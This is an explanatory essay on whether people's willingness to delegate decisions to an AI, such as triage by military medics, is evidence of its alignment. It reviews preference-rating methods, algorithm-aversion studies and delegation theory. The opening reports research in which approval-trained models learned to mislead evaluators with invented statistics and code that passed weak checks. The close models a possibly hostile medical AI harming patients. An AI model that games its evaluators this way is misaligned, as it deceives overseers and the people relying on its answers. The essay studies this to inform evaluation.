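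After the model was trained, evaluators approved its outputs more often, by 14.3 percentage points on programming and by 6.0 or 9.4 points on the reading task, depending on how the researchers had modelled approval. The outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9% in programming and from 41.0% to 65.1% in one version of the reading task. In that version, evaluators' overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing between two possible answers.

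Wen and colleagues also trained models on correctness instead of approval. Those models became more accurate, and when they were wrong they misled people far less often. This suggests that the approval signal, rather than training in general, caused the misleading answers.

On the reading task, the trained model argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence, including statistics. This fits the idea that raters reward polish. The programming task fits it less well, because the model's programs became harder to read. Evaluators who couldn't follow the code relied on a few simple tests of their own, which the faulty programs passed. Training therefore favoured whatever got past the evaluators' checks, whether fluent argument or tangled code. An evaluator who controlled only for fluency would have missed the tangled code.

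Both models were tiny by current standards, and the programming model didn't learn from people's judgements. The researchers rewarded it for passing the two easiest tests in the dataset, because evaluators tended to check programs in a similar way. The experiment shows that training on approval can make a model's output more convincing without making it more correct, but not how far this has happened in the systems people use now.

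Medics' answers about whether they would delegate to an AI can be better evidence of its alignment before a developer trains on those answers than after. Suppose medics' willingness to delegate tracks alignment fairly well among systems that nobody has trained to win their approval. If a developer then trains a system on their answers, or builds a hundred versions and keeps the one they like best, the system's score will rise even if its alignment doesn't, and part of that score will probably come from whatever else medics respond to.

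### Adjusting for style

The main reply to this view is that evaluators can measure style and allow for it. The method, called style control, starts from the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning many pairwise choices into ratings. Each system has a skill score, and the probability that raters prefer system A to system B depends on the difference between the two scores. Style control adds a term for the difference in style. With length as the only feature of style, the model is:

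P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−d), where d = (skill of A − skill of B) + b × (length of A − length of B)

Here d is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds that raters prefer A, and b is the effect of length. The evaluator can estimate b from the data because A writes more than B on some questions and less on others. If raters choose A more often when its answer is longer than B's, b is positive.

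Suppose A has an advantage of 0.6 in log-odds before any adjustment, so raters prefer it about 65% of the time (1 ÷ (1 + e^−0.6) ≈ 0.65). If the fitted model attributes 0.4 of that advantage to A's longer answers, the remaining 0.2 corresponds to a win rate of about 55%, which is the model's estimate of how often A would win if both answers were the same length.

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) applied this to medicine in *MedArena*. On their website, clinicians ask their own questions, see answers from two randomly chosen, unnamed language models, and pick the one they prefer. By November 2025 the site had collected 1,571 choices among 12 models from 357 users. The preferred answers were longer, with a median of 4,386 characters compared with 3,804 for the others. But when Wu and colleagues controlled for length, headers, lists, bold text and citations, the models' adjusted ratings correlated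 at 0.96 with their original ratings.

This is reassuring for anyone worried that length and formatting decide such rankings. Length was no longer a statistically significant predictor once the model included the other features. Its coefficient was 0.118 (95% interval −0.073 to 0.322), so the data are compatible with no effect, but also with one large enough to raise a 50% win rate to 58%.

Style still predicted clinicians' choices, despite the correlation of 0.96. Bold text had a coefficient of 0.631, so if two models were otherwise equal, an answer with one standard deviation more bold text than usual, relative to its rival, would win about 65% of the time. Lists counted against an answer. Such effects can be large in single comparisons but have little effect on the overall ranking, because a model gains from bold text only to the extent that it uses more than its rivals do.

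A correlation would also stay high if style control narrowed every gap between models by the same proportion, because it measures relative positions, not distances. Some gaps in MedArena did narrow a lot. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking led Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 257 rating points before the adjustment and 161 after it, though each rating is uncertain by roughly 50 points either way. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking also lost first place, though Wu and colleagues' text and ratings table differ on which model replaced it. Style control therefore kept the broad order but changed which model came first, because the top models were close. Evaluators who use ratings to pick a single system to delegate to care most about the top.

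Style control also doesn't show whether the clinicians' choices were right. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians may have preferred persuasive but incorrect answers. Clinicians gave written reasons for only 153 choices, and about a third of those reasons concerned depth and detail, while about a fifth concerned accuracy.

### Physicians and automated judges

A simpler way to allow for length is to split the comparisons by which answer was longer. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) did this with newer models in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*. They had 149 US physicians compare unlabelled answers from three general-purpose models and OpenEvidence, a tool built for clinicians. The questions were clinical, mostly in the physicians' own specialties, and the physicians judged, among other things, which answer was more factually accurate.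 The figures below are win differences, the percentage of comparisons a system won on accuracy minus the percentage it lost.

| System | When its answer was longer | When its answer was shorter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +2.1 | −23.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +7.1 | −20.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +6.1 | −25.5 |
| OpenEvidence | +35.9 | +17.2 |

Every system did better on accuracy, by 19 to 32 points, when its answer was the longer one. Length doesn't fully explain the results, since OpenEvidence won more often than it lost even when its answer was shorter. The company OpenEvidence ran the survey and paid the physicians, but the researchers had no affiliation with it, and one of them analysed the results without knowing which system was which.

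Part of the gap may reflect which opponents the systems faced. GPT-5.5 had the lowest accuracy ratings and wrote the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons. When another system wrote the longer answer, it may therefore have been facing GPT-5.5 more often than usual, unless Feng and colleagues balanced the opponents within each group as they did in their main analysis. This can't explain GPT-5.5's own gap of 25 points, because it never faced itself.

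Evaluators increasingly use language models instead of human raters, and length seems to affect these models' judgments too. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 clinical questions, then had each model rank all eight answers to every question. An answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average, after controlling for the question, the judge, the model that wrote it and its position in the list. In simulated consultations with patients, the difference was 1.66 to 3.00 places, depending on how much of the conversation the judges saw.

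These gains look much larger than the effect of length on MedArena's clinicians, but the two results aren't directly comparable. Wu and colleagues held formatting fixed when they estimated the effect of length. Ansari and colleagues did not adjust for formatting, so their figure may include the effect of any headings and bold text that came with the extra length. They also note that longer answers may have ranked higher because they contained more useful detail, and their check against physicians' judgements is incomplete. It is therefore unclear from the automated rankings whether the longer answers were better.

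### When length and confidence are earned

All these adjustments share the problem that an answer may be longer because it contains more useful information. Suppose two systems recommend the same drug, but only one warns that the drug interacts with another medicine the patient takes. That answer is longer, and it deserves to win. If such cases are common, the estimated effect of length will include the value of the warnings, and style control will remove credit the system earned.

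In the worked example, length accounted for 0.4 of A's advantage of 0.6. If half of that 0.4 came from useful content, A's fair advantage is 0.4, or a win rate of about 60%. The fair win rate is the original 65% if all of the length effect came from useful content, and 55% if none of it did. The preferences and character counts are the same in all three cases, so collecting more of them would give a more precise estimate of b but wouldn't show how much of the length effect came from useful content.

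Style control can also remove too little, because it adjusts only for the features that someone has counted. Wu and colleagues counted length and formatting but not warmth, confident wording or invented statistics. If A also gains from confident wording, its fair win rate could be below 55%.

An experiment can separate these explanations by changing the style while keeping the content fixed, or the reverse. Ansari and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues paired long answers with unrelated questions. Some automated judges still gave those answers high scores, even though the detail in them couldn't help the person who asked, so those judges were rewarding length itself. Steyvers and colleagues' comparison of long and short explanations is close to an equivalent test on people. The long explanations contained more reasoning as well as more words, so the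 comparison doesn't fully isolate length, but the reasoning didn't help participants tell right answers from wrong ones.

Expressions of confidence can also be justified. The probability that the language models in Steyvers and colleagues' study assigned to their own answers distinguished correct answers from wrong ones much better than participants could. The researchers then looked only at cases where the explanation's wording matched this probability, expressing doubt when it was low and certainty when it was high. In those cases, participants estimated more accurately how likely the answers were to be right, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Removing all expressions of confidence to stop them from swaying raters would also have removed the information that helped these participants. For a delegation study, it would be better to check first whether each system's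 stated confidence matches how often it is right, at least on the parts of the task that have a right answer.

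## The case that it reflects the adviser's label and the kind of task

According to the third view, raters usually know little about the particular system, so they fall back on general beliefs about people, machines and the kind of task. Even if an evaluator matched two decision-makers' responses for length, polish and confidence, raters could still be more willing to delegate to one than the other if told that one is a doctor and the other an AI. Their willingness might change again if the task were booking flights instead of treating patients. If this view is right, willingness to delegate carries little information about the system, including whether it is aligned.

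Experiments have found that people sometimes prefer to get a judgement from a human rather than an algorithm, which psychologists call "algorithm aversion", and sometimes prefer the reverse, which they call "algorithm appreciation".

### Watching an algorithm make mistakes

In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey had people play a university admissions officer. Participants predicted the class percentile ranks of real business students from details such as test scores and work experience, and a statistical model made predictions from the same details. Some participants first made 15 practice predictions, some saw the model's predictions, some did both, and some did neither. All but the last group also saw the correct answers. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine their pay for ten more students, at $1 for each prediction within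 five percentiles of the truth.

This choice is closer to delegation than taking advice is, because participants had to commit before seeing any of the ten predictions and could not overrule the model afterwards.

People's errors were 15–29% larger than the model's in the three studies that used this task, and 90–97% larger in two others, which asked people to rank US states by number of airline passengers. Yet in all four studies that varied what participants saw beforehand, those who had seen the model's predictions were less likely to choose it. Across the five studies, 741 people saw both sets of predictions, and the model did better for 83% of them. Even those people chose the model less often than people who had never seen it perform, and the difference was statistically significant in three of the four studies.

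Confidence followed the same pattern. In the first study, people with no practice rated their confidence in the model at 3.04 out of 5, compared with 2.49 for people who had seen only its predictions. People who had seen only their own predictions were less confident in themselves than people with no practice (2.47 against 2.70), but the difference was not statistically significant.

Unrealistic expectations may account for some of the disappointment. In the largest study, people with no practice expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it managed 6. They expected to get about 17 right themselves, but people managed about 2. Practice roughly halved both expectations, so participants noticed they were bad at the task. But their general confidence in themselves hardly changed, while their confidence in the model fell. Most people who were equally confident in both still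 bet on the human.

The model was equally accurate whether or not participants had watched it, so differences in its quality cannot explain the differences in their choices. But these studies do not isolate the effect of the label "algorithm", because the human and the model made different mistakes. Some participants may also have preferred their own judgement to anyone else's. Dietvorst and colleagues checked this by asking people to choose between the model and another participant. People who had seen the model perform were still less likely to choose it, although participants overall seemed more willing to bet on it against a stranger than against themselves.

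### The same advice under two labels

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, gave participants identical advice and changed only how they described its source. They asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, gave them an estimate of 163 pounds, and let them guess again. Each participant read one of two true descriptions of the estimate. Some read that it was the average estimate of people in an earlier experiment, and others read that an algorithm had calculated it from such people's estimates.

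The weight of advice was 0.45 when the advice was labelled as coming from an algorithm and 0.30 when it was labelled as coming from people. Someone whose first guess was 140 pounds would move to about 150 if told the advice came from an algorithm and about 147 if told it came from people. The gap was similar when participants predicted where songs would place in the charts (0.37 against 0.21) and how attractive a stranger would find a possible date (0.38 against 0.26). Logg and colleagues also asked 119 academic researchers to predict the result of the dating experiment, and on average they expected people to favour the human advice.

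Participants also favoured the algorithm when their pay depended on the choice. Using the airline task from Dietvorst and colleagues, Logg and colleagues found that 88% of people chose to base their bonus on the model's estimate rather than another participant's. When the alternative was their own estimate, 66% chose the model's.

The two sets of experiments conflict less than their titles suggest. Participants in Logg and colleagues' experiments had not seen the algorithm make mistakes. In Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments, participants who had not seen the model perform either preferred it or had no clear preference. An evaluator could therefore find either algorithm appreciation or algorithm aversion with the same system, depending on whether raters have seen it fail.

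The gap between 88% and 66% also matters for how researchers word their questions. Someone asked whether she would delegate to an AI compares it with herself, and may refuse because she trusts her own judgement more than anyone else's. Requiring her to choose between two AIs removes that comparison.

These results come mostly from laypeople, and experts may react differently. Logg and colleagues gave the same forecasting questions to 301 online participants and 70 US national security professionals. The laypeople gave more weight to the algorithm's advice, while the professionals gave little weight to advice from either source. As a result, the professionals' forecasts were less accurate than the laypeople's when the advice was labeled as coming from an algorithm. Military medics are experts too, so they may be reluctant to delegate for reasons unrelated to a system's priorities.

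### Moral decisions and triage

Moral decisions may differ from guessing a weight, which has a right answer and harms no one if the guess is bad. *Who should decide how limited healthcare resources are prioritized?* (Rolison, Gooding and colleagues, 2024) describes work by Bigman and Gray (2018), who found that people did not want machines to make moral decisions in medicine, in parole cases or about military drones. This was partly because people thought machines lacked a mind, meaning the ability to reason, plan and feel. That objection applies to machines as a category, so a developer could not overcome it by changing which patient an AI treats first.

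Rolison and colleagues tested how firm such preferences are when patients are prioritised by need, a setting close to DARPA's. Participants thought that hospital staff had more capacity for thought and feeling, and that computer programs made fewer errors and were less biased. They initially preferred the staff, but their preference switched to the program when the researchers described one that performed better than the staff, especially at avoiding errors and bias.

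### What the two meta-analyses found

In *AI aversion or appreciation?*, Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) combined 442 results from 163 studies, with 82,078 participants, to work out when people prefer AI and when they prefer humans. They propose that people favour AI only if they think it is more capable than a human at the task and see no need for personal treatment. The effect sizes are in Cohen's d, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. Positive values here mean a preference for AI.

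The average effect was d = 0.27 when both conditions held and d = −0.50 otherwise. If ratings follow a bell curve, one person's rating of the AI would be higher than another person's rating of the human about 58% of the time in the first case and 36% in the second.

MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* reports that people tend to prefer AI for predicting a product's sales, which they see as impersonal. They tend to avoid it for diagnosing skin cancer or recommending films, even where it performs as well as people do, because they want someone to consider their own case. Rolison and colleagues describe similar evidence from Longoni and colleagues (2019), whose participants resisted medical assessments by computer more when they were the patient than when the patient was an average person.

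However, coders judged how capable AI would seem in each setting and how personal the task was, so their ratings are only a proxy for what the participants believed. Participants in different positions may also disagree. As MIT Sloan notes, a recruiter may think that ranking CVs is impersonal work well suited to AI, while an applicant may feel that the same software ignores who they are. Willingness to delegate to that software would then depend on which of them the evaluator asked.

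The type of task also leaves a lot unexplained. For tasks that met both conditions, Qin and colleagues' supplement gives a range of −0.14 to 0.67 after the removal of eight outliers. About 80% of comparable new results should fall within that range, so some studies would still find aversion where the theory predicts appreciation. When coders thought AI was the more capable, whether the task was emotional made no statistically significant difference (the average was 0.18 for emotional tasks and 0.07 for unemotional ones).

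Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found a mild aversion to AI on average (d = −0.21). The aversion shrank from −0.42 in studies from 2015–2019 to −0.12 in those from 2020 onwards. The later studies showed no aversion in judgements of AI's competence and performance (0.02), but people's feelings about AI and behaviour towards it still showed some. The newest studies date from 2023, so they predate the systems that people now consider delegating to.

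Zehnle and colleagues also compared different kinds of study:

| Comparison | Average effects (d) | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| AI with extensive autonomy vs. limited autonomy | −0.28 vs. −0.05 | < .001 |
| Human alternative is an expert vs. a non-expert | −0.27 vs. 0.01 | .012 |
| Same people judge both AI and human vs. different people judge each | −0.38 vs. −0.19 | .040 |
| High-stakes task vs. low-stakes task | −0.28 vs. −0.17 | .11 |
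| Behaviour measured vs. not measured | −0.14 vs. −0.23 | .29 |
| Subjective task vs. objective task | −0.26 vs. −0.19 | .37 |

The result for autonomy is the most relevant to delegation. People showed almost no aversion to AI with limited autonomy but a clear aversion to AI that acted largely on its own. This fits Park and colleagues' finding that people refused AI advisers more often when the advisers would act for them. Studies of autonomous AI may differ from the rest in other ways, because the comparison between them wasn't randomized. Still, an evaluator should expect people to say they are less willing to let an AI decide than to take its advice, even if the system is the same.

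The result for expertise helps explain Logg and colleagues' findings. Their human advisers were other participants, not specialists, and aversion was absent in studies where the human alternative was not an expert. A medic choosing between an AI and an experienced trauma surgeon is comparing the AI with an expert.

### Where the meta-analyses agree and disagree

Both analyses found that people judge AI less favorably when they judge it alongside a human than when separate groups judge each. Zehnle and colleagues found twice as much aversion in the side-by-side studies, and Qin and colleagues found stronger appreciation in the studies with separate groups. A forced choice between a human and an AI is also a side-by-side comparison, so it may make people look more reluctant to delegate to the AI than separate ratings would. However, when Logg and colleagues let people choose between advice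 from an algorithm and from another participant, 75% chose the algorithm.

The analyses disagree about whether people favour AI more in what they say than in what they do. Qin and colleagues found that appreciation was more pronounced in stated attitudes than in behaviour, which suggests that people use AI less readily than their stated preferences imply. Zehnle and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with slightly weaker aversion in studies that measured behaviour (−0.14) than in the others (−0.23), but the difference was not statistically significant. They conclude that effects shrink as studies become more realistic, although measuring behaviour, paying participants for their choices and running the study in the field made no significant difference individually. There is no dependable way to predict what people will do with AI from what they say about it in general.

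They also disagree about robots. Qin and colleagues found stronger appreciation for physical robots than for software, while Zehnle and colleagues found that robots provoked the most negative responses, averaging −0.83. Only 13 of their 440 results concerned robots, so either finding could depend heavily on which robots the researchers included. An evaluator who wanted to subtract a standard "AI penalty" from a delegation score would not know what number to use.

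### Which tasks people would hand over

Willingness to delegate varies with the task even when people have no particular system to judge. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey, conducted between April and July 2026, of 289 US adults who had used AI. Each person read about nine tasks from a pool of 45 and rated how much of each they would want an AI to do, from 0 (none) to 4 (all of it), if it could do the task completely.

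Willingness to delegate averaged 2.40 for travel and 2.37 for communication, but 1.95 for medicine and physical health and 1.51 for mental health and emotional support. People said they would hand over the whole task in 25% of answers about communication and 10% of answers about mental health. Since Wheeler and colleagues named no system, alignment could not have caused these differences. If a developer's travel assistant scored higher than a rival's therapy assistant, that might show only that people would rather delegate travel.

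Higher stakes did not by themselves explain the reluctance. After Wheeler and colleagues adjusted for other factors, willingness to delegate was not significantly related to how much a task affected people's own long-term well-being or identity, or the well-being of people they cared about. Zehnle and colleagues also found that aversion was not significantly stronger for high-stakes tasks. Trust in an AI agent to do the task did predict willingness, with each extra point of trust on a five-point scale associated with about half a point more delegation. This trust was again in AI agents generally. Because 62% of the sample had a positive attitude to AI, the averages may be higher than in the wider population.

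Many people also wanted something between full delegation and none. One participant would let an AI find times for an appointment, but only if it asked for approval before confirming one. This person could not accurately answer a question that offers only "delegate" or "don't delegate".

### Patients who preferred a less accurate doctor

In *Exploring Patient Perspectives, Engagement, and Output Quality* (Donner, Knauer and colleagues, 2025), 36 patients awaiting hip replacements at a Berlin hospital in 2024 said whether they would rather get information from a doctor, even if it was worse, or significantly better information from an AI with no doctor present. Before surgery, 12 of them discussed the operation with a doctor alone. For another 12, a doctor typed their questions into ChatGPT and read out the answers. For the last 12, ChatGPT drew on the hospital's own information.

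On average, every group preferred the doctor. If these patients had been choosing by accuracy alone, they would have chosen the AI, so the result seems to strongly support the third view. But the preference was only slight to moderate, with group averages from about 0.6 to 2.3 on a scale where 1 meant a slight preference for the doctor and 2 a moderate one.

Choosing the AI also meant giving up all contact with a doctor, so patients who chose the doctor may have wanted someone to reassure them or to notice that they had misunderstood. They were choosing who would inform them, not who would decide whether to operate. The groups were small, and Donner and colleagues filled them in order of arrival instead of at random. Even before using the chatbot, patients in the ordinary ChatGPT group preferred the doctor more strongly than those in the last group did, so the difference between the groups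 is no evidence that a worse chatbot made people prefer doctors.

### Hiding the source

A blinded comparison of systems on the same task, like McVay and colleagues' study, avoids much of this problem. Neither a general dislike of AI nor a general reluctance to delegate triage can explain why the medics in that study trusted one anonymous decision-maker more than another.

Labeling two decision-makers as AIs can make medics less willing to delegate to either without changing which one they prefer. Suppose medics who think both are human would delegate to the aligned one 70% of the time and to the misaligned one 50% of the time. If learning that both are AIs lowers each rate by 15 points, the aligned one still leads by 20 points. The lead would change only if the label affected the two rates differently, which could happen if one system made more visible mistakes and medics forgave mistakes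 less readily in a machine.

When the source is hidden, however, raters may supply a label of their own. Dstl's medics judged a "lead medic", and many may have pictured a person. If so, their answers show how willing they are to delegate to a human who decides as the AI does. When the armed forces deploy such a system, medics will know that it is an AI acting on its own, and Zehnle and colleagues found aversion under those conditions. Blinded results may therefore overstate how many medics would hand over a real decision.

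### When the label is a reasonable clue

Some label effects are also sensible responses to missing information. Of Zehnle and colleagues' 440 results, 275 involved no stated comparison between the AI's performance and the human's. Someone who knows only that an adviser is "an algorithm" or "a doctor" has to guess how good the adviser is, and the label is some evidence.

In *Beyond algorithm aversion*, Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025) gave participants the same kinds of facts about a human expert and an algorithm, then asked which they would choose to invest their money. Each offered an expected return of 3% or 21%, and each either left the final say to the participant or did not. Participants rated their preference from 1 (definitely the human) to 7 (definitely the algorithm). The average was 3.75 when the money was imaginary and 4.09 when participants had £1 to invest, and neither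 differed significantly from the midpoint of 4. In the imaginary version, the average rose to 6.20 when only the algorithm offered the higher return and fell to 1.78 when only the human did.

In a third experiment, where a human or an algorithm picked a romantic date, people slightly preferred the human (3.5). They also cared more about keeping the final say than about the accuracy of the match, whereas investors cared mostly about returns. So the kind of task still made a difference when people had equal information, but the human or machine label had a much smaller effect than what each adviser offered.

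Competence does not fully explain whether people prefer a human or an AI. In Zehnle and colleagues' analysis, people remained averse to AI that performed as well as the human (−0.23), and the aversion was no longer statistically significant only when the AI performed better (−0.11). In Logg and colleagues' weight-guessing experiment, both labels described a figure based on other people's estimates, so participants had little reason to think the algorithm's figure was more accurate.

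Accountability could justify some of the remaining preference for humans. A medic can ask a colleague to explain a decision, and the colleague may face discipline for a reckless one. One participant in Rolison and colleagues' study worried that a coding error could go unchecked and be hard to correct. Neither Dietvorst and colleagues nor Logg and colleagues varied who would answer for a mistake, so their experiments cannot show how much this concern contributes to the preference. A medic who refuses to delegate to an AI for this reason may be right to refuse, even if she believes it would choose exactly the same patients to treat as she would. In that case, her refusal is no evidence that the AI is misaligned.

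## Would an ideal delegator choose the best-aligned system?

The view that willingness to delegate tracks alignment assumes that a rater who was not swayed by length, confidence or labels would be most willing to delegate to the best-aligned system. Economists and political scientists have studied a closely related question for decades. In their models, a "principal" can hand a decision to an "agent" who knows more than she does but may want something different. The principal reasons without error, so the models show how much her choice of agent could reveal about alignment under ideal conditions.

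The basic result favours the first view. *Theories of Delegation in Political Science* (Bendor, Glazer and Hammond) calls it the "ally principle", by which a principal delegates to agents with similar goals. *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2009) describes the best-known model behind it, from the economist Bengt Holmström. The right decision for the principal is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The agent knows the number and the principal doesn't, but the agent wants a decision higher by b, the agent's bias. The principal does best to let the agent choose any number up to 1 − b. An agent with a bias of 0.1 may therefore choose anything up to 0.9, and one with a bias of 0.3 only up to 0.7. Once the bias reaches 0.5, the principal does just as well to fix the decision at 0.5 herself.

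The ally principle depends on other things being equal. *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (2024) proves that making an agent more misaligned never increases the principal's gain from delegating if the agent's information stays the same. Jo (2010) notes in *The Ally Principle and Bureaucratic Structure* that the principle holds in standard models if agents differ only in their preferences, but not if they also differ in ability.

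The answer also depends on what the principal is deciding. Jo describes a model in which a legislature dealing with low-ability agencies gives more discretion to an agency that disagrees with it, but would still rather appoint one that agrees. Even an ideal delegator can therefore rank the same agents in opposite orders when deciding how much to delegate and when deciding whom to delegate to.

### A better agent with worse aims

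Suppose a medic wants someone else to decide how many units of blood each casualty gets. The agent's decision differs from the one she would make with full knowledge of the injuries by b + e. Here b is the agent's bias, and e is a random error that averages zero and has variance s. If the harm grows with the square of the difference, the expected cost of delegating is:

E[(b + e)²] = b² + 2b × E[e] + E[e²] = b² + s

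The middle term disappears because the errors average zero.

Agent A has exactly the same priorities as the medic (b = 0) but often misjudges how much blood a patient has lost (s = 4). Agent B judges this more accurately (s = 1), but it gives less weight than she does to saving blood for later casualties, so it gives every patient one unit too many (b = 1). The medic's expected loss is 0 + 4 = 4 with Agent A and 1 + 1 = 2 with Agent B, so an ideal delegator picks B, although A is better aligned. If both agents had an error variance of 1, her expected loss would be 1 with A and 2 with B, and she would pick A.

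An evaluator who sees the delegator pick B can conclude only that B's squared bias is less than A's plus 3, where 3 is the difference between their error variances. B might be better aligned than A, or it might have a bias of up to about 1.7 units while A has none. If the error variances are equal, the evaluator can tell from her choice which agent has the smaller bias. A delegation choice therefore measures alignment only if the evaluator holds competence constant or measures it separately.

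An alignment score doesn't necessarily identify the agent that shares the medic's priorities. If the score measures how close each agent's decisions come to the ones she would make with full knowledge, B, the agent she chooses, also gets the better score, even though A is the one that shares her priorities.

The medic's own skill also matters if she can decide for herself. Her bias is zero by definition, so only her error variance counts. If it is 5, she should be willing to delegate to either agent. If it is 3, she should delegate only to B, and if it is 1, to neither. So a novice and an expert with identical priorities could make different choices about delegating to the same system, and both could be right.

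This trade-off doesn't depend on squaring the errors. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models an agent who investigates several projects and, if the investigation succeeds, picks a favourite. Suppose the principal knows nothing about the projects. An agent who shares her preferences perfectly but succeeds half the time gets her, on average, 50% of the most she could gain. An agent whose favourite is worth 80% as much to her as her own favourite, but who succeeds 90% of the time, gets her 72%.

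Real delegators make similar choices. In *Personnel is Policy*, Bellodi, Morelli and colleagues (2026) studied which officials oversee new US federal regulations. Agency leaders often have to choose between politically aligned officials and those with more expertise, and they tend to choose expertise. They do so even though rules overseen by misaligned officials take longer, attract more negative public comments and are more likely to face a court challenge.

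### When misalignment affects competence

Bias and error are separate properties in the blood example, but a difference of opinion can also make an agent more competent. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (Ilinov, Matveenko and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a president who appoints a minister to choose between two policies, only one of which is right. Suppose the president is 90% sure that the first policy is right. A minister can find out for certain, but will make the effort only if he expects it to raise his chance of choosing correctly by more than 30 percentage points. A minister who is also 90% sure expects a rise of only 10 points, so he picks the first policy without checking. A minister who thinks the odds are even expects a rise of 50 points, so he investigates and always chooses correctly.

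The president should appoint the second minister, even though the first agrees with her more. Both ministers want the right policy and differ only in their beliefs, but Ilinov and colleagues show that a difference in preferences can have the same effect. Disagreement helps only up to a point. When agents can also choose what kind of evidence to look for, the best agent leans the same way as the principal, but less strongly.

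Anesi and Seidmann find that a principal can do better by delegating to a moderately biased amateur, who can't tell some situations apart, than to an expert with the same bias. An evaluator therefore can't correct every delegation score by subtracting a fixed amount for skill.

### Delegating everything or one kind of decision

The medic in the blood example knew each agent's bias and error. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) ask when someone who is uncertain about an AI's beliefs and values should delegate to it. They consider the AI's value alignment, the accuracy of its beliefs, and its reach, meaning the options and situations open to the AI but not to the delegator.

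Their most demanding case is universal delegation, in which the delegator would rather hand over any possible decision than make it herself. If the AI shares her values, she must "totally trust" its beliefs, which means that whenever she learns it expects some quantity to be at least a certain amount, she must expect at least that amount too. If its values may differ from hers, she must also come to agree with its preferences once she learns its beliefs and values.

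The proof shows why universal delegation requires so much agreement. Suppose the delegator would prefer one action and the AI another, even after she learned what the AI believes and values. Someone could then construct a decision between those two actions in which the choice matters only if the AI has those beliefs and values. The AI would pick the action she likes less, so she would do better to decide for herself. One such disagreement is therefore enough to rule out universal delegation.

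Delegating one kind of decision can be right despite much larger disagreements. In one of Herrmann and colleagues' examples, Alice should let Bob decide whether to open a box that holds −$400, $25, $100 or $225, each equally likely. On her own, she would leave it closed and get nothing, because opening it would lose her $12.50 on average. Bob can first look in another box, which rules out one of the four amounts. But he values money by its square root, so losing $400 counts only a third more for him than gaining $225 (20 against 15), and he takes some gambles that Alice would refuse.

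If Bob had Alice's values, he would open the box only after ruling out the $400 loss, and she would gain about $29 on average. With his actual values, she gains about $23. His misalignment costs her about $6, but she is still better off than if she had decided alone. Herrmann and colleagues add a $50 fee for Bob and conclude that Alice should still delegate, but with the payoffs they list, she would lose about $2 on average even if she paid only when he opened the box. With a small enough fee, she should still delegate.

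Greater reach can justify delegation even if the delegate is no more accurate. In another example, Alice has access to three boxes and Bob to five, and both open a box only if its average payoff isn't negative. Alice gains about 0.67 per box and Bob 1.90, because the two extra boxes never lose money. If Bob charged her 1 for every box, his interests would conflict with hers, but she would still gain 0.90 by delegating, which is more than she gains alone. Greater reach can also be a reason not to delegate if it gives the AI harmful options that the delegator doesn't have.

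All these results concern idealised agents. Herrmann and colleagues assume that both the person and the AI have consistent beliefs and preferences and always choose the action with the highest expected value, and that the AI is certain of its own beliefs and values. The proof about universal delegation also requires a wide enough range of possible actions that a decision can be constructed around any disagreement. When the person doesn't know which decisions will come up, the framework covers only choices to accept or refuse a gamble.

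Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that real AI systems may have inconsistent preferences, but argue that this makes universal delegation even harder to justify. That is reasonable, but inconsistency also weakens the argument for delegating just one kind of decision, because the AI may not handle the next decision as it handled the last.

Delegation studies usually cover one kind of decision, such as triage. An ideal rater could delegate triage to a system whose values are very different from hers. Her willingness to delegate every possible decision would be much stronger evidence of alignment, but she would rarely have good reason to agree to that.

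### When the AI may be hostile

An ideal delegator's choice can also depend on how cautious she is. In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2026) consider a hospital that doesn't know whether its AI is trying to help patients or harm them. The AI selects patients for a risky procedure, which is worth 1 if the patient needs it and −1 if not. The hospital knows what share of each age group needs the procedure and can fix the share that the AI treats.

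Among patients aged 40 to 75, 70% need the procedure. If the hospital ignores the AI, its best policy is to treat all of them, for an average payoff of 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40. Suppose the hospital lets the AI choose which 70% to treat. At best, an aligned AI treats exactly the patients who need the procedure, for a payoff of 0.70. At worst, a misaligned AI treats all the patients who don't need it (30% of the group) and fills the remaining places with patients who do (40%), for a payoff of 0.10.

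Delegating therefore improves the best case by 0.30 and worsens the worst case by the same amount. Fudenberg and Liang prove that the gain and loss are always equal if there is no limit on how much the AI could learn from patients' data. A hospital that gives the worst case more than half the weight should ignore the AI, and one that gives it less than half should rely on the AI fully.

The hospital can benefit from restricting the AI to less revealing data, because this limits how badly a misaligned AI could choose. As the hospital becomes more cautious, it should stop relying on the AI first for patients over 75, of whom 10% need the procedure, then for those aged 40 to 75, and last for those aged 18 to 39, of whom 52% need it. The hospital has the most to gain from the AI when about half of a group needs the procedure, because treating everyone or no one in that group works badly.

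Two ideal delegators with the same evidence about the same AI can therefore make opposite choices because one worries more about the worst case. A refusal doesn't necessarily mean that the delegator thinks the AI is misaligned. In the blood example, a more accurate agent was always more attractive. But when the AI may be hostile, better information improves the best case and also enables a misaligned AI to do more harm.

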